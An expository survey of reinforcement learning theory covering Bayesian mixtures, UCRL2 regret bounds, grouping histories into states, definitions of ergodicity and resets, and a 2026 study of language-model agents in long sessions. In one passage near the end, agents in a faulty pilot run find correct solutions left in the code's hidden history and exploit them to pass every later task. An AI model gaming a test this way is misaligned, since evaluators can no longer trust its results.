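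In the two-room example, the gradient can be zero even when the agent earns far less than the maximum. Suppose the agent starts in a random room and has two internal states. At every step, it tosses one coin to pick its internal state and another to choose a lever. A slight change to the lever probabilities has no first-order effect on reward, because $2p(1-p)$ is flat at $p = \tfrac12$. Changing the memory rule has no effect either, as long as the agent behaves the same way in both internal states. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, although the agent earns 0.5 per step and could earn 1. In practice, random errors in the estimated gradient may well push the agent away from this point, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

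### Bellman's equation over histories

General reinforcement learning avoids the search for a good summary by taking the whole history as the state. Leike writes Bellman's equation accordingly, and for the optimal value it becomes

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h_{<t}\, a)\; \frac{\gamma_t\, r + \Gamma_{t+1}\, V_\nu^*(h_{<t}\, a\, e)}{\Gamma_t},$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. The equation holds in every environment and for every discount function, as long as some discount weight remains. If rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists, and it need not involve chance. The coin toss that helped in the two rooms was useful only because the agent had no memory.

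No hidden state appears in the equation. If the environment is a POMDP, the probability $\nu(e \mid h_{<t}\, a)$ is the denominator of the belief update, so the sum over hidden states is inside the environment's definition. Often the sum isn't needed. From the second step on, the two rooms are equivalent to a rule that gives reward 1 whenever the agent pulls a different lever than last time. An agent that uses this rule makes the same predictions and gets the same reward as one that models two rooms.

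To handle an unknown environment, AIXI replaces $\nu$ with the mixture $\xi$. The weights of the candidate environments then serve as a belief, but they express uncertainty about which rules are true as well as about the current situation. AIXI therefore does not need a known model, provided that the true environment is among the candidates. This change does not help Q-learning, because its convergence theorem requires every table entry to be visited infinitely often, and no history occurs twice.

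## Finite state: learning when no situation repeats

Q-learning and most other algorithms for MDPs learn by averaging over repeated visits. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state 100 times. The fraction of those times that a certain next state followed estimates its probability with a standard error of at most 0.05, which falls to at most 0.005 after 10,000 visits. An environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions has only $SA$ pairs to learn about, so after $T$ steps the average pair has $T/(SA)$ visits. With 100 states and 4 actions, a million steps give an average of 2,500 visits per pair. An agent that explores badly may neglect some pairs, but it must then visit others more often than average.

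### From visit counts to a regret bound

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned visit counts into a guarantee on regret. Their algorithm, UCRL2, starts out knowing only the sets of states and actions, and repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities of each pair from its record.
2. It puts a margin around each estimate and treats every MDP that lies within all the margins as plausible. For a pair with $N$ visits at time $t$, the absolute errors in the transition probabilities may add up to at most $\sqrt{14\,S \ln(2At/\delta)/N}$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the user accepts.
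3. Among the plausible MDPs, it picks the one that allows the highest average reward and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has doubled its visits to some pair, and then starts again.

The optimism in the third step makes the agent explore. If the chosen MDP is close to the truth, the agent earns nearly the optimal reward. If not, the policy leads the agent to the state-action pairs it has overrated, and the new data correct the estimates.

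The guarantee depends on how quickly the agent can get around. Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter for this, which is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, provided the agent takes the fastest policy:

$$d = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\text{steps that } \pi \text{ takes from } s \text{ to } s'].$$

A corridor of 51 rooms in which the agent moves one room per step has diameter 50. If each move fails half the time, the diameter is 100. If one of the doors locks permanently behind the agent, the diameter is infinite.

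Suppose $d$ is finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after any number of steps $T > 1$ is at most

$$34\, d\, S \sqrt{A\, T \ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Leike describes this as a bound for ergodic MDPs, but the bound requires only a finite diameter. Jaksch and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches every state, a much stronger condition.

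A short calculation gives the main factors. When the agent tries a pair it has visited $N$ times before, the optimistic MDP can be wrong about the next state by an amount of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. Being in the wrong state loses the agent at most about $d$ units of reward, because it can reach a better state in $d$ steps on average and misses at most one unit per step. The loss on this visit is therefore of order $d\sqrt{S/N}$. Summing $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $n$ visits to a pair gives about $2\sqrt{n}$. If $SA$ pairs share $T$ visits, the sum of these square roots is largest when every pair gets the same number of visits, and it is then of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $d\sqrt{S}$ gives $dS\sqrt{AT}$.

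Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{dSAT}$ in some MDP with the given $S$, $A$ and $d$. A rough calculation explains this form too. Suppose one of the $SA$ state-action pairs is slightly better than the rest, like one good machine in a row of $SA$ slot machines, and the agent may need $d$ steps to get from one try to the next. It then has time for $T/d$ tries, each affecting about $d$ units of reward. The unavoidable regret for $m$ plays on $n$ slot machines is of order $\sqrt{nm}$, so here it is of order $d\sqrt{SA \cdot T/d} = \sqrt{dSAT}$.

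The two bounds are far apart. Take $S = 100$, $A = 4$ and $d = 50$, and ignore constants and logarithms. By the upper bound, the average regret per step falls to 0.1 after

$$T = \frac{d^2 S^2 A}{0.1^2} = 10^{10}$$

steps, and by the lower bound after $dSA/0.1^2$ steps, which is 2 million. At one step per second, that is 317 years against 23 days. These numbers only indicate the scale. With the constants and logarithm included and $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee of UCRL2 requires about $8 \times 10^{14}$ steps. The lower-bound theorem assumes at least ten actions and, for an example like this, a somewhat larger diameter. Its small constant also means that it never rules out an average regret of 0.1.

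Later work has narrowed the gap. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt{d\,\Gamma S A T}$ for a variant of UCRL2, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that any one action can lead to. If $\Gamma$ is 5 in the example, 10 million steps are enough, again ignoring constants. UCRL-V, from *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), matches the lower bound up to logarithms. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) replaces the diameter with the difference in long-run total reward between the best and worst starting states, which is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. But all these theorems assume that $S$ is finite, as does *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities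 for Average-Reward RL* (2025).

A better algorithm cannot remove this restriction. For any large number of steps $T$, there are MDPs for which $dSA$ is about equal to $T$, and every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{T \cdot T} = 0.015\,T$ in at least one of them. So no algorithm can guarantee an average regret per step below 0.015 by a fixed time in all finite MDPs. The diameter also grows with the number of states, since it is at least $\log_A S - 3$.

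Rules that change over time are a milder case. If an MDP changes $\ell - 1$ times in $T$ steps and its diameter never exceeds $d$, a version of UCRL2 that restarts on a fixed schedule has regret of order $\ell^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}\, dS\sqrt{A}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is still sublinear in $T$ for a few changes, but if the MDP changes at every step, then $\ell = T$ and the bound is worse than the trivial bound of $T$, which holds whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1.

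The diameter matters only because regret compares the agent with the best it could have earned from the start. Another measure counts the steps at which a discounted agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal from its current state. Leike cites a 2012 bound on this count by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. Up to logarithms, the bound is of order $M/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, where $M$ is the number of transitions with nonzero probability. It does not depend on the diameter, but $M$ still has to be finite.

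### Counting histories

Without a finite set of states, the agent can rely only on its history, and no history occurs twice. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, there are $8^{10}$ histories of length 10, over a billion, and the agent sees only one of them.

If UCRL2 used histories as states, every state-action pair it had to evaluate would have a count of zero. Its margins for such a pair are so wide that, however long it ran, it could not rule out that any given action in its current situation would earn the maximum reward forever. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) identifies the same problem in Bellman's equation over histories. The right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, so no algorithm can learn by estimating how often histories occur.

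To learn anything, the agent has to apply what it observed after one history to other histories. In an MDP it can do this because different histories can end in the same state. An agent that uses a mixture relies on the candidate environments instead. Each candidate is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts after every possible history, so a single percept is evidence about the rule, and therefore about what would follow histories that have never occurred.

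### Dominance and the prediction bound

The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each environment in the class. If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, one of these terms is $w(\mu)\,\mu$, and the sum cannot be smaller than that term:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\, \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

This property, called dominance, holds for every history of every length. It is almost trivial, but the whole theory of learning with mixtures depends on it.

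The bound on prediction errors starts from dominance, which means that the ratio $\mu/\xi$ never exceeds $1/w(\mu)$. Its logarithm therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, and neither does the expected value of this logarithm under $\mu$, which is known as the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Second, the probability of a history's percepts is a product of one factor per percept, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. If $\delta_k$ is the expected divergence between the two predictions of the $k$th percept, given everything before it, then no $\delta_k$ is negative and $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots \le \ln(1/w(\mu))$.

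Third, the divergence between two distributions is at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences. Together these steps give

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{e} \big(\mu(e \mid h_{<k} a_k) - \xi(e \mid h_{<k} a_k)\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

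For a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the right-hand side is $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$, so the expected squared error is 0.01 or more on at most 1,386 steps, even if the agent runs forever. AIXI's weights are about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which gives the bound from the first section, $K(\mu) \ln 2$ plus a constant.

The bound in this argument depends on the length of the environment's description, not on the number of states or visits. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent pulls the left lever at prime-numbered steps and the right lever at all others. Its state includes the time, so a table over its states would never fill up. But its program is short, so a mixture over all computable environments makes few errors in predicting it. An arbitrary MDP with 100 states and 4 actions is much harder to predict. It has $400 \times 99 = 39{,}600$ free transition probabilities, and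 writing each to 10 bits takes 396,000 bits, which gives a bound of about 274,000.

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. For example, an environment may reward pulling the left lever for the first million steps and the right lever ever after. Until the switch, the mixture may give most of its weight to the simpler rule that the left lever is always rewarded, in which case it will make its worst error after a million steps of near-perfect prediction.

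### Learning the value of one's own policy

An agent needs to predict more than the next percept, because value depends on the whole future. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, its action probabilities are the same under $\mu$ and $\xi$, so they cancel in the ratio. The expected divergence between the two distributions over everything from step $t$ on is therefore the rest of the same series of divergences, $\delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots$. This remainder shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because the whole series has a finite sum.

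The normalised value lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do, and the expectation of such a quantity can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi \big| V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 (\delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots)} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

On-policy value convergence means that the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do approaches the truth. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that this happens with probability 1. The result holds for every policy, every discount function and every environment in the class, whether or not any situation repeats.

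With $\gamma = 0.99$, all but 1 per cent of the discount weight lies within 459 steps. For a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the expected divergence over the next 459 steps can reach 0.02 at no more than $459 \times 13.9/0.02$ time steps, or about 318,000. At all other times, the agent's expected error about its own value is below 0.11. The 318,000 steps are far fewer than the 10 billion for UCRL2, but UCRL2 learns to act nearly optimally, while this agent only learns how well it is doing.

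The prediction bound does not cover actions the agent never tries. Suppose an agent can choose between two doors, and two candidate environments differ only in what lies behind the right-hand door. If the agent always takes the left-hand door, its percepts give no evidence for one candidate over the other. The ratio of their weights never changes, and the agent's estimate for the right-hand door can stay wrong forever.

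Leike distinguishes on-policy learning, where the agent learns the value of the policy it is following, from off-policy learning, where it learns the value of another policy, usually the optimal one. Q-learning learns off-policy, but to do so it must visit every state-action pair infinitely often. A Bayesian mixture does not need repeated visits, but it guarantees only on-policy learning. To learn off-policy, the agent must also try enough actions, and AIXI may not.

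### Grouping histories into states

Mixtures over large classes require enormous computation, so researchers have also looked for ways to get finite states back. In 2009 Hutter proposed feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for a map $\phi$ that sorts all possible histories into finitely many groups, which serve as states. The last four screen images of an Atari game define such a map, and so does the last lever pulled in the two identical-looking rooms. Hutter also gives the example of classical physics, where two successive snapshots of the positions are approximately enough because their difference gives the velocities. For slot machines, he notes that the numbers of wins and losses on each machine are enough, though these keep growing.

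The original aim was to group histories so that the groups form the states of an MDP. This requires the probabilities of the next group and reward to be the same after every history in a group. The small MDP then has the same optimal values as the original environment, and every method for finite MDPs applies, including those that count visits to states.

In 2014 Hutter showed that this condition is stricter than necessary, using an example with four raw states in two groups. The agent has no choices to make, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives the rewards and the unnormalised values for $\gamma = 0.9$, with letters in place of Hutter's binary labels.

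| Raw state | Group | Reward on leaving | Next raw state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | low | 0.237 | X or Y, equally likely | 4.74 |
| Y | low | 0 | X | 4.74 |
| X | high | 0.763 | W or Z, equally likely | 5.26 |
| Z | high | 1 | W | 5.26 |

The groups do not form an MDP, because the process stays in the low group half the time from W and never from Y. Someone who sees only the groups could predict better by remembering the previous one. If the process has just been in the low group twice in a row, it must be in Y and will move to the high group next.

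Both raw states in a group nevertheless have the same value, because their differences in reward and transitions cancel. W's reward is 0.237 higher than Y's, but half the time W leads to the low group when Y would have led to the high one, which lowers W's value by $0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times (5.26 - 4.74) \approx 0.237$. Averaging over W and Y in any proportion, and likewise over X and Z, gives an ordinary two-state MDP with values 4.74 and 5.26.

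In general, suppose $Q^*(h,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on, is the same for all histories in a group. Bellman's equation then holds after each of these histories, with the same left side and with values on the right that depend only on the next group. Any weighted average of these equations also holds, and it is Bellman's equation for an MDP with the averaged transition probabilities. Since that equation has only one solution, the small MDP has the right values and optimal policy. Hutter calls it a surrogate MDP because the groups do not really behave like it.

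If the values within a group differ by up to $\varepsilon$, the surrogate's optimal policy loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the original environment. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 20,000, so the values have to be very close. The two rooms from the previous section show that a small difference can cause a large loss. Without normalisation, pulling the correct lever has an optimal value of 100 and pulling the wrong one has a value of 99, because it wastes only one step. If the agent puts both rooms in one group, the values for each lever differ by only 1 within the group, but the surrogate's optimal policy pulls the same lever forever and earns at most 1 in total.

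Having the same best action for all the histories in a group is also not enough. Hutter gives an example with two raw states and actions α and β, for an agent that cares only about the next reward. In the poor state, α gives a reward of 1/6 and β gives 0. In the rich state, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the poor state, and β leads to either state with equal probability. Someone who merges the two states and compares long-run averages finds 1/6 for α and 1/4 for β, and wrongly picks β.

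### A bound on the number of states

If only $Q^*$ matters, one can use $Q^*$ itself to define the groups. Without normalisation, each value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Divide this range into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ for each action, and put two histories in the same group if their values fall into the same interval for every action. The number of groups is then at most the number of intervals raised to the power $|\mathcal{A}|$. To keep the loss below a chosen $\varepsilon'$, one needs $\varepsilon = \varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^2/2$, and this leads to Hutter's bound:

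$$|\mathcal{S}| \;\le\; \left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss of at most 0.1 (1 per cent of the highest possible value), the bound is $30{,}000^2$, or 900 million states. With four actions it is about $8 \times 10^{17}$. These bounds are large, but they hold for every environment, no matter how many percepts there are, how complicated the rules are or how far back the environment's memory reaches. In this sense, every discounted problem with finitely many actions is approximately a finite one.

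Constructing this grouping requires already knowing $Q^*$, which would make the grouping unnecessary. Hutter raised this objection himself, but he thinks the theorem matters for the search among candidate maps, because a learner need not reject a map just because its groups fail to form an MDP.

Hutter hoped to make the number of states grow only in proportion to the number of actions by grouping histories according to their optimal value and best action alone. He left open whether the surrogate's policy would still be nearly optimal. Majeed reports in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the 2016 journal version of Hutter's paper contains a counterexample. Majeed conjectures that the idea works if histories share a group only when they have the same set of nearly optimal actions. Tests on random MDPs found no exception, but there is no proof. Majeed did reduce the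 original bound's dependence on the number of actions from exponential to logarithmic by breaking each decision into a series of simpler ones.

### Q-learning on groups that are not Markov

A surrogate MDP is useful only if the agent can learn it. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, proved that plain Q-learning can learn one. The agent keeps one table entry for each pair of group and action and updates it as usual. The table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the step sizes meet the usual conditions, every group stays reachable under any policy, and $Q^*$ is the same for all histories in a group. No history has to occur twice, because the agent learns from repeated visits to each group.

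In the usual proof for MDPs, each update moves the table toward $Q^*$ on average, by the same rule every time. Here the rule depends on the whole history, since different histories in a group can have different transition probabilities. But every rule has $Q^*$ as its fixed point and shrinks the distance to it by the same factor $\gamma$, so the order in which the rules apply doesn't matter. The condition on $Q^*$ is also necessary, because a table with one entry per group cannot hold two different values for the same group.

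Majeed and Hutter tested the theorem on the four raw states above. They started the two entries at 8 and 3, and the average over 40 runs converged to the correct values. In a second test, the agent had to enter the right key, and the chance that the environment accepted it depended on the share of keys accepted over the agent's whole life. No finite number of hidden states can reproduce this. Q-learning still found the right values with three groups, which record whether the environment has rejected zero, one, or at least two keys since it last accepted one. The rewards also depended on the acceptance probability, in exactly the way that keeps the values constant. The experiment therefore confirms that such environments exist, but gives no reason to think they are common.

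Exact agreement of the values is hard to achieve in practice, and Majeed and Hutter left the approximate case open. They point out that grouping is a special case of function approximation, where the agent fits a formula to the values instead of storing each one, and that Q-learning can diverge with function approximation. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which the table converges in ergodic non-Markovian environments. But the limit may still be a poor guide to action, as it was in the two rooms. The paper also cites a case where the limit is nearly optimal, in which the groups are windows of recent measurements and the agent's initial belief about the hidden state loses its influence over time.

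### The search for a good grouping

Everything so far takes the grouping as given. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, observe that most practical algorithms either cut the history down to a fixed window or compress it with a recurrent neural network. Feature reinforcement learning is more ambitious, since the agent is supposed to compare many maps and choose one based on its experience. This requires a cost function that scores each map.

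A map's own surrogate MDP can't be used to score the map. Hutter notes that the surrogate's solution always satisfies its own Bellman equation, even if the map puts all histories into a single group. In the two rooms, the one-state surrogate is consistent, and its error shows up only in comparison with a finer map. If the groups also record which lever the agent pulled last, the value of pulling left is 100 in one group and 99 in the other, so merging them loses this difference. Hutter orders maps using comparisons of this kind. If the candidates include a map that preserves $Q^*$ exactly, an exhaustive search finds one with as few groups as possible. But the procedure assumes infinite data and visits to all the relevant groups.

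Hutter's 2009 criterion was a code length, the number of bits needed to describe the sequence of groups given the actions, plus the number needed to describe the rewards given the groups. With a very coarse map, the rewards take many bits to describe, and with a very fine one, the groups do. In the example with four raw states, two groups are enough to get every value right, but they make the rewards unpredictable, so describing the process takes more than twice as many bits per step as with all four states. With enough data, the criterion therefore selects all four.

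Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, tried a criterion closer to what the agent needs. They added a complexity penalty to the squared error in the Q-learning update along the agent's history, and minimised the total over both the map and the values. Others judged maps by the reward they lead to. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, assumes that at least one candidate map yields a true MDP. It builds on the regret bound of UCRL2, which limits how far rewards can fall short when the agent uses the right map. Hutter reported that total regret over $n$ steps for this family of algorithms grows roughly as $n^{1/2}$ to $n^{2/3}$, and thought the algorithms might also work with surrogate MDPs. One obstacle he saw was that they maximise average reward, while his theorems concern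 discounted reward.

When Leike reviewed the field in 2016, no one had found a good cost function. In a 2021 thesis, Majeed offered ideas as a foundation for algorithms that learn such groupings, but most of the thesis's results assume that the grouping is already given.

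## Ergodicity: several definitions and what they buy

The convergence theorem for Q-learning and the regret bound of UCRL2 do not apply if the agent can get permanently stuck in one part of the environment. Ergodicity is supposed to rule this out, but researchers use the word for several formal conditions, and an environment can satisfy one but not another.

### Every policy or some policy

Three definitions show the range:

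- Leike requires that every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps.
- Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, take their definition from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Every deterministic stationary policy must have a single recurrent class, which contains all the states. A stationary policy chooses its action by the current state alone, and a recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state.
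- Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, require only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1.

In a finite MDP, Leike's definition and the textbook's are equivalent, even though Leike's also covers policies with memory. Suppose some policy, however complicated, takes infinitely long on average to reach a state $s$. Then some group of states excludes $s$ and has, in every state, an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the group. Otherwise the agent would have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching $s$ every few steps, whatever it did, and the expected time would be finite. A deterministic stationary policy that always picks such an action never reaches $s$ from inside the group, so the textbook definition fails too.

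*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires aperiodicity, meaning that no policy may cycle the agent through the states with a fixed period.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use a weaker definition, calling an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other by following a suitable policy. In a finite MDP this is the same as Ryabko and Hutter's condition, because an agent that picks its actions at random will eventually take every route. This property is usually called communicating, a term that *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces to a 1973 paper by Bather. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

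Leike calls this property "weakly communicating", but most authors use that name for a weaker condition, which Platzman introduced in 1977. The weaker condition allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, as long as it can get from any of the remaining states to any other.

A robot in three rooms can be in an environment that is ergodic under some of these definitions and not under others. The rooms A, B and C form a circle, and at each step the robot either waits or moves from A to B, B to C or C to A. A robot that always waits never reaches another room, so the environment is not ergodic by Leike's definition. It is not ergodic by the textbook definition either, since under this policy each room is a recurrent class of its own. But a robot that always moves visits each room every third step, so the environment is ergodic by Ryabko and Hutter's definition and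 by Moldovan and Abbeel's. It is also communicating and weakly communicating.

Another common condition, unichain, relaxes the textbook definition by allowing states that the agent eventually stops visiting. Every deterministic stationary policy must still have a single recurrent class. According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, a deterministic MDP is unichain if and only if every two cycles share a state. Waiting in A and waiting in B are cycles with no common state, so the three-room environment is not unichain. Small changes to the rooms produce every possible combination of the four properties. In the table, "ergodic" has Leike's meaning.

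| Version of the three rooms | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can never wait | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It can never wait, but may go from A straight to C | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It can wait anywhere (the original) | no | no | yes | yes |
| It can never wait in A or B, and C has no exit | no | yes | no | yes |
| It must leave A at once and can then only wait in B and C or move between them | no | no | no | yes |
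| It can wait anywhere, and C has no exit | no | no | no | no |

An ergodic MDP is therefore both unichain and communicating. Neither of these properties implies the other, but each implies weakly communicating. The first version would still fail the stricter definition, which also requires aperiodicity, because the robot is in room A exactly every third step. It would pass if each move had a one-in-ten chance of failing.

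In the fourth version the robot always ends up in C, so going there is not a mistake. Only in the last version could it have avoided the dead end. Leike's informal description, that the agent can recover from any mistakes, fits the communicating property better than it fits his formal definition, which rules out even a robot that can choose to stand still.

With infinitely many states, some of these equivalences no longer hold. Suppose an agent on an endless line moves one step left or right at each toss of a fair coin. It visits every position infinitely often with probability 1, but the expected time to reach a neighbouring position is infinite. If the states are whole histories, as in the theory of AIXI, no environment is ergodic or communicating, because no history ever recurs. Ryabko and Hutter concluded that it is enough for an agent to be able to get back to a high level of reward,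 without returning to the same state. Leike's recoverability condition also concerns reward rather than states.

### Exploration as a bounded detour

Weak communication is enough to make the best possible long-run average reward the same from every starting state, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An agent that has made mistakes for a million steps can still reach the same average from then on as one that has made none.

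In a communicating MDP, one can also bound the reward an agent loses by trying every action in every state. Take 100 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 50 and rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that knows the quickest routes needs at most 50 steps on average to reach any state, plus one to try an action there. Trying each of the 400 state-action pairs 100 times therefore takes at most $40{,}000 \times 51$ steps on average, or about 2 million. Even if the agent gets no reward during that time, the loss averaged over a billion steps is only about 0.002 per step. But if one of the 400 pairs leads to a dead end with no reward, the agent enters it during the first round of trials and gets nothing for the rest of the billion steps.

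Exploration algorithms can therefore be simple, and Moldovan and Abbeel note that many just favour states they have rarely visited. They also note that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot return to any earlier state, and most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm considers only policies after which the agent can return to its starting state with a probability that the user chooses. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm applies a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

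The stronger definition makes learning easier still. If every policy reaches every state, the agent visits them all while following whatever policy currently looks best, so it doesn't have to seek any out. It only has to try an unusual action now and then. For this case, Burnetas and Katehakis published an algorithm in 1997 whose regret after $T$ steps is asymptotically the lowest possible, a computable constant times $\log T$.

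In a communicating MDP, the agent also has to plan how to travel between states. The corresponding lower bound remained open for decades, until Boone and Maillard (2025) derived it in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*. They showed that computing the bound is NP-hard and left an algorithm that attains it to future work.

### Resets

Many research environments have dead ends, but agents still learn in them because the environment resets to the start. Atari games work this way and, as Leike observes, give an agent little reason to explore carefully.

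In the last version of the three rooms, the robot can enter C and never get out. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone carries it back to A. The robot then stays in C for 100 steps on average, and it can get from any room to any other, so the reset has made the environment communicating. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes interventions by their probability per step. It puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. If a person intervenes only every few hours or days, the agent runs for 100,000 to a million steps on its own.

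An agent can also learn to reset itself. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), one policy learns the task while a second learns to return to the starting position. In one test, the game of ball in cup, every state is recoverable. An agent with only the first policy and no outside resets did not learn to catch the ball, while an agent with both policies did. A communicating environment guarantees a way back, but a learner may not take it often enough to get the practice it needs. In three of the other environments, the agent still needed outside help if it knocked a puck out of reach or jumped off a cliff.

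How many resets an agent needs depends on which states it can act safely from. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) divides the agent's life into episodes, each of which begins where the last one ended. It assumes that some policy can avoid a reset from every state in which an episode begins. If this holds only for the first state, every algorithm has some problem on which the number of resets grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The agent doesn't know the rules, so it may leave the safe region before learning where that region ends.

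### Language-model agents in sessions without resets

Tests of AI agents built on language models usually start each task in a fresh session, although coding and personal assistants now often work through many tasks in one session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks both ways. In GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone with email, calendar and contacts, agents worked on up to 20 tasks in a row, and any damage they did to the data remained. In SWE-Bench Pro, they fixed up to 40 software issues in a row. There the conversation and the agent's own files carried over, but each task began with the correct version of the code.

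Two of the three main models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, solved nearly as many tasks as in fresh sessions, with average losses of 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell more than average success rates did. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three of its runs fell by 7.6 points.

This is partly because agents reuse their own earlier work without checking it. One agent wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts that stopped at 130 records, then reused it for later tasks. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap.

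Carrying on without a reset seldom made a task impossible, since the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of its runs barely changed. The losses are therefore not evidence that the agents fell into traps. Froger and colleagues did not separate the effects of damaged data, outdated beliefs, long histories and reduced effort. Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because all three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro when they could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history instead of summaries.

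Resets also affect what agents learn in training. On SWE-Bench Pro, a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, did 20.2 points worse in long sessions than in fresh ones. After reinforcement learning on separate GAIA2-style tasks, the gap was 21.9 points. Training on the same tasks in sequences of six, each placed after a long earlier session, reduced it to 6.0. Training on single tasks placed after a long earlier session reduced it to 6.3, so most of the improvement came from the earlier session.

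In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty set-up left the correct solutions in the hidden history of the code. Agents in long sessions discovered this during the early tasks and solved every task from the third on. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions because each reset erased what the agent had found.

### When the average over many runs is misleading

Baumann and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different property, the ergodicity of rewards. It depends on the policy as well as the environment. Imagine many copies of an agent that all follow the same policy. The rewards are ergodic if, with probability 1, the average over all copies at any single step equals the average over the whole life of one copy:

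$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_T}{T} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A weaker version requires this equality only in the limit of large $t$. Baumann and colleagues prove that it holds if the policy has a single recurrent class, the process is aperiodic, and there are finitely many states with rewards that depend only on the transitions between them. In an ergodic MDP, this result covers every stationary policy under which the process is aperiodic.

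Even in a communicating MDP, one robot's average reward over time can differ from the average over many robots. Suppose robots start in random rooms of the original three-room example and always wait, and only room A gives a reward of 1. The average over many robots is 1/3 at every step, but each robot's average over time is either 1 or 0. Conversely, if every room gives a reward of 1, the rewards are ergodic no matter how many dead ends there are.

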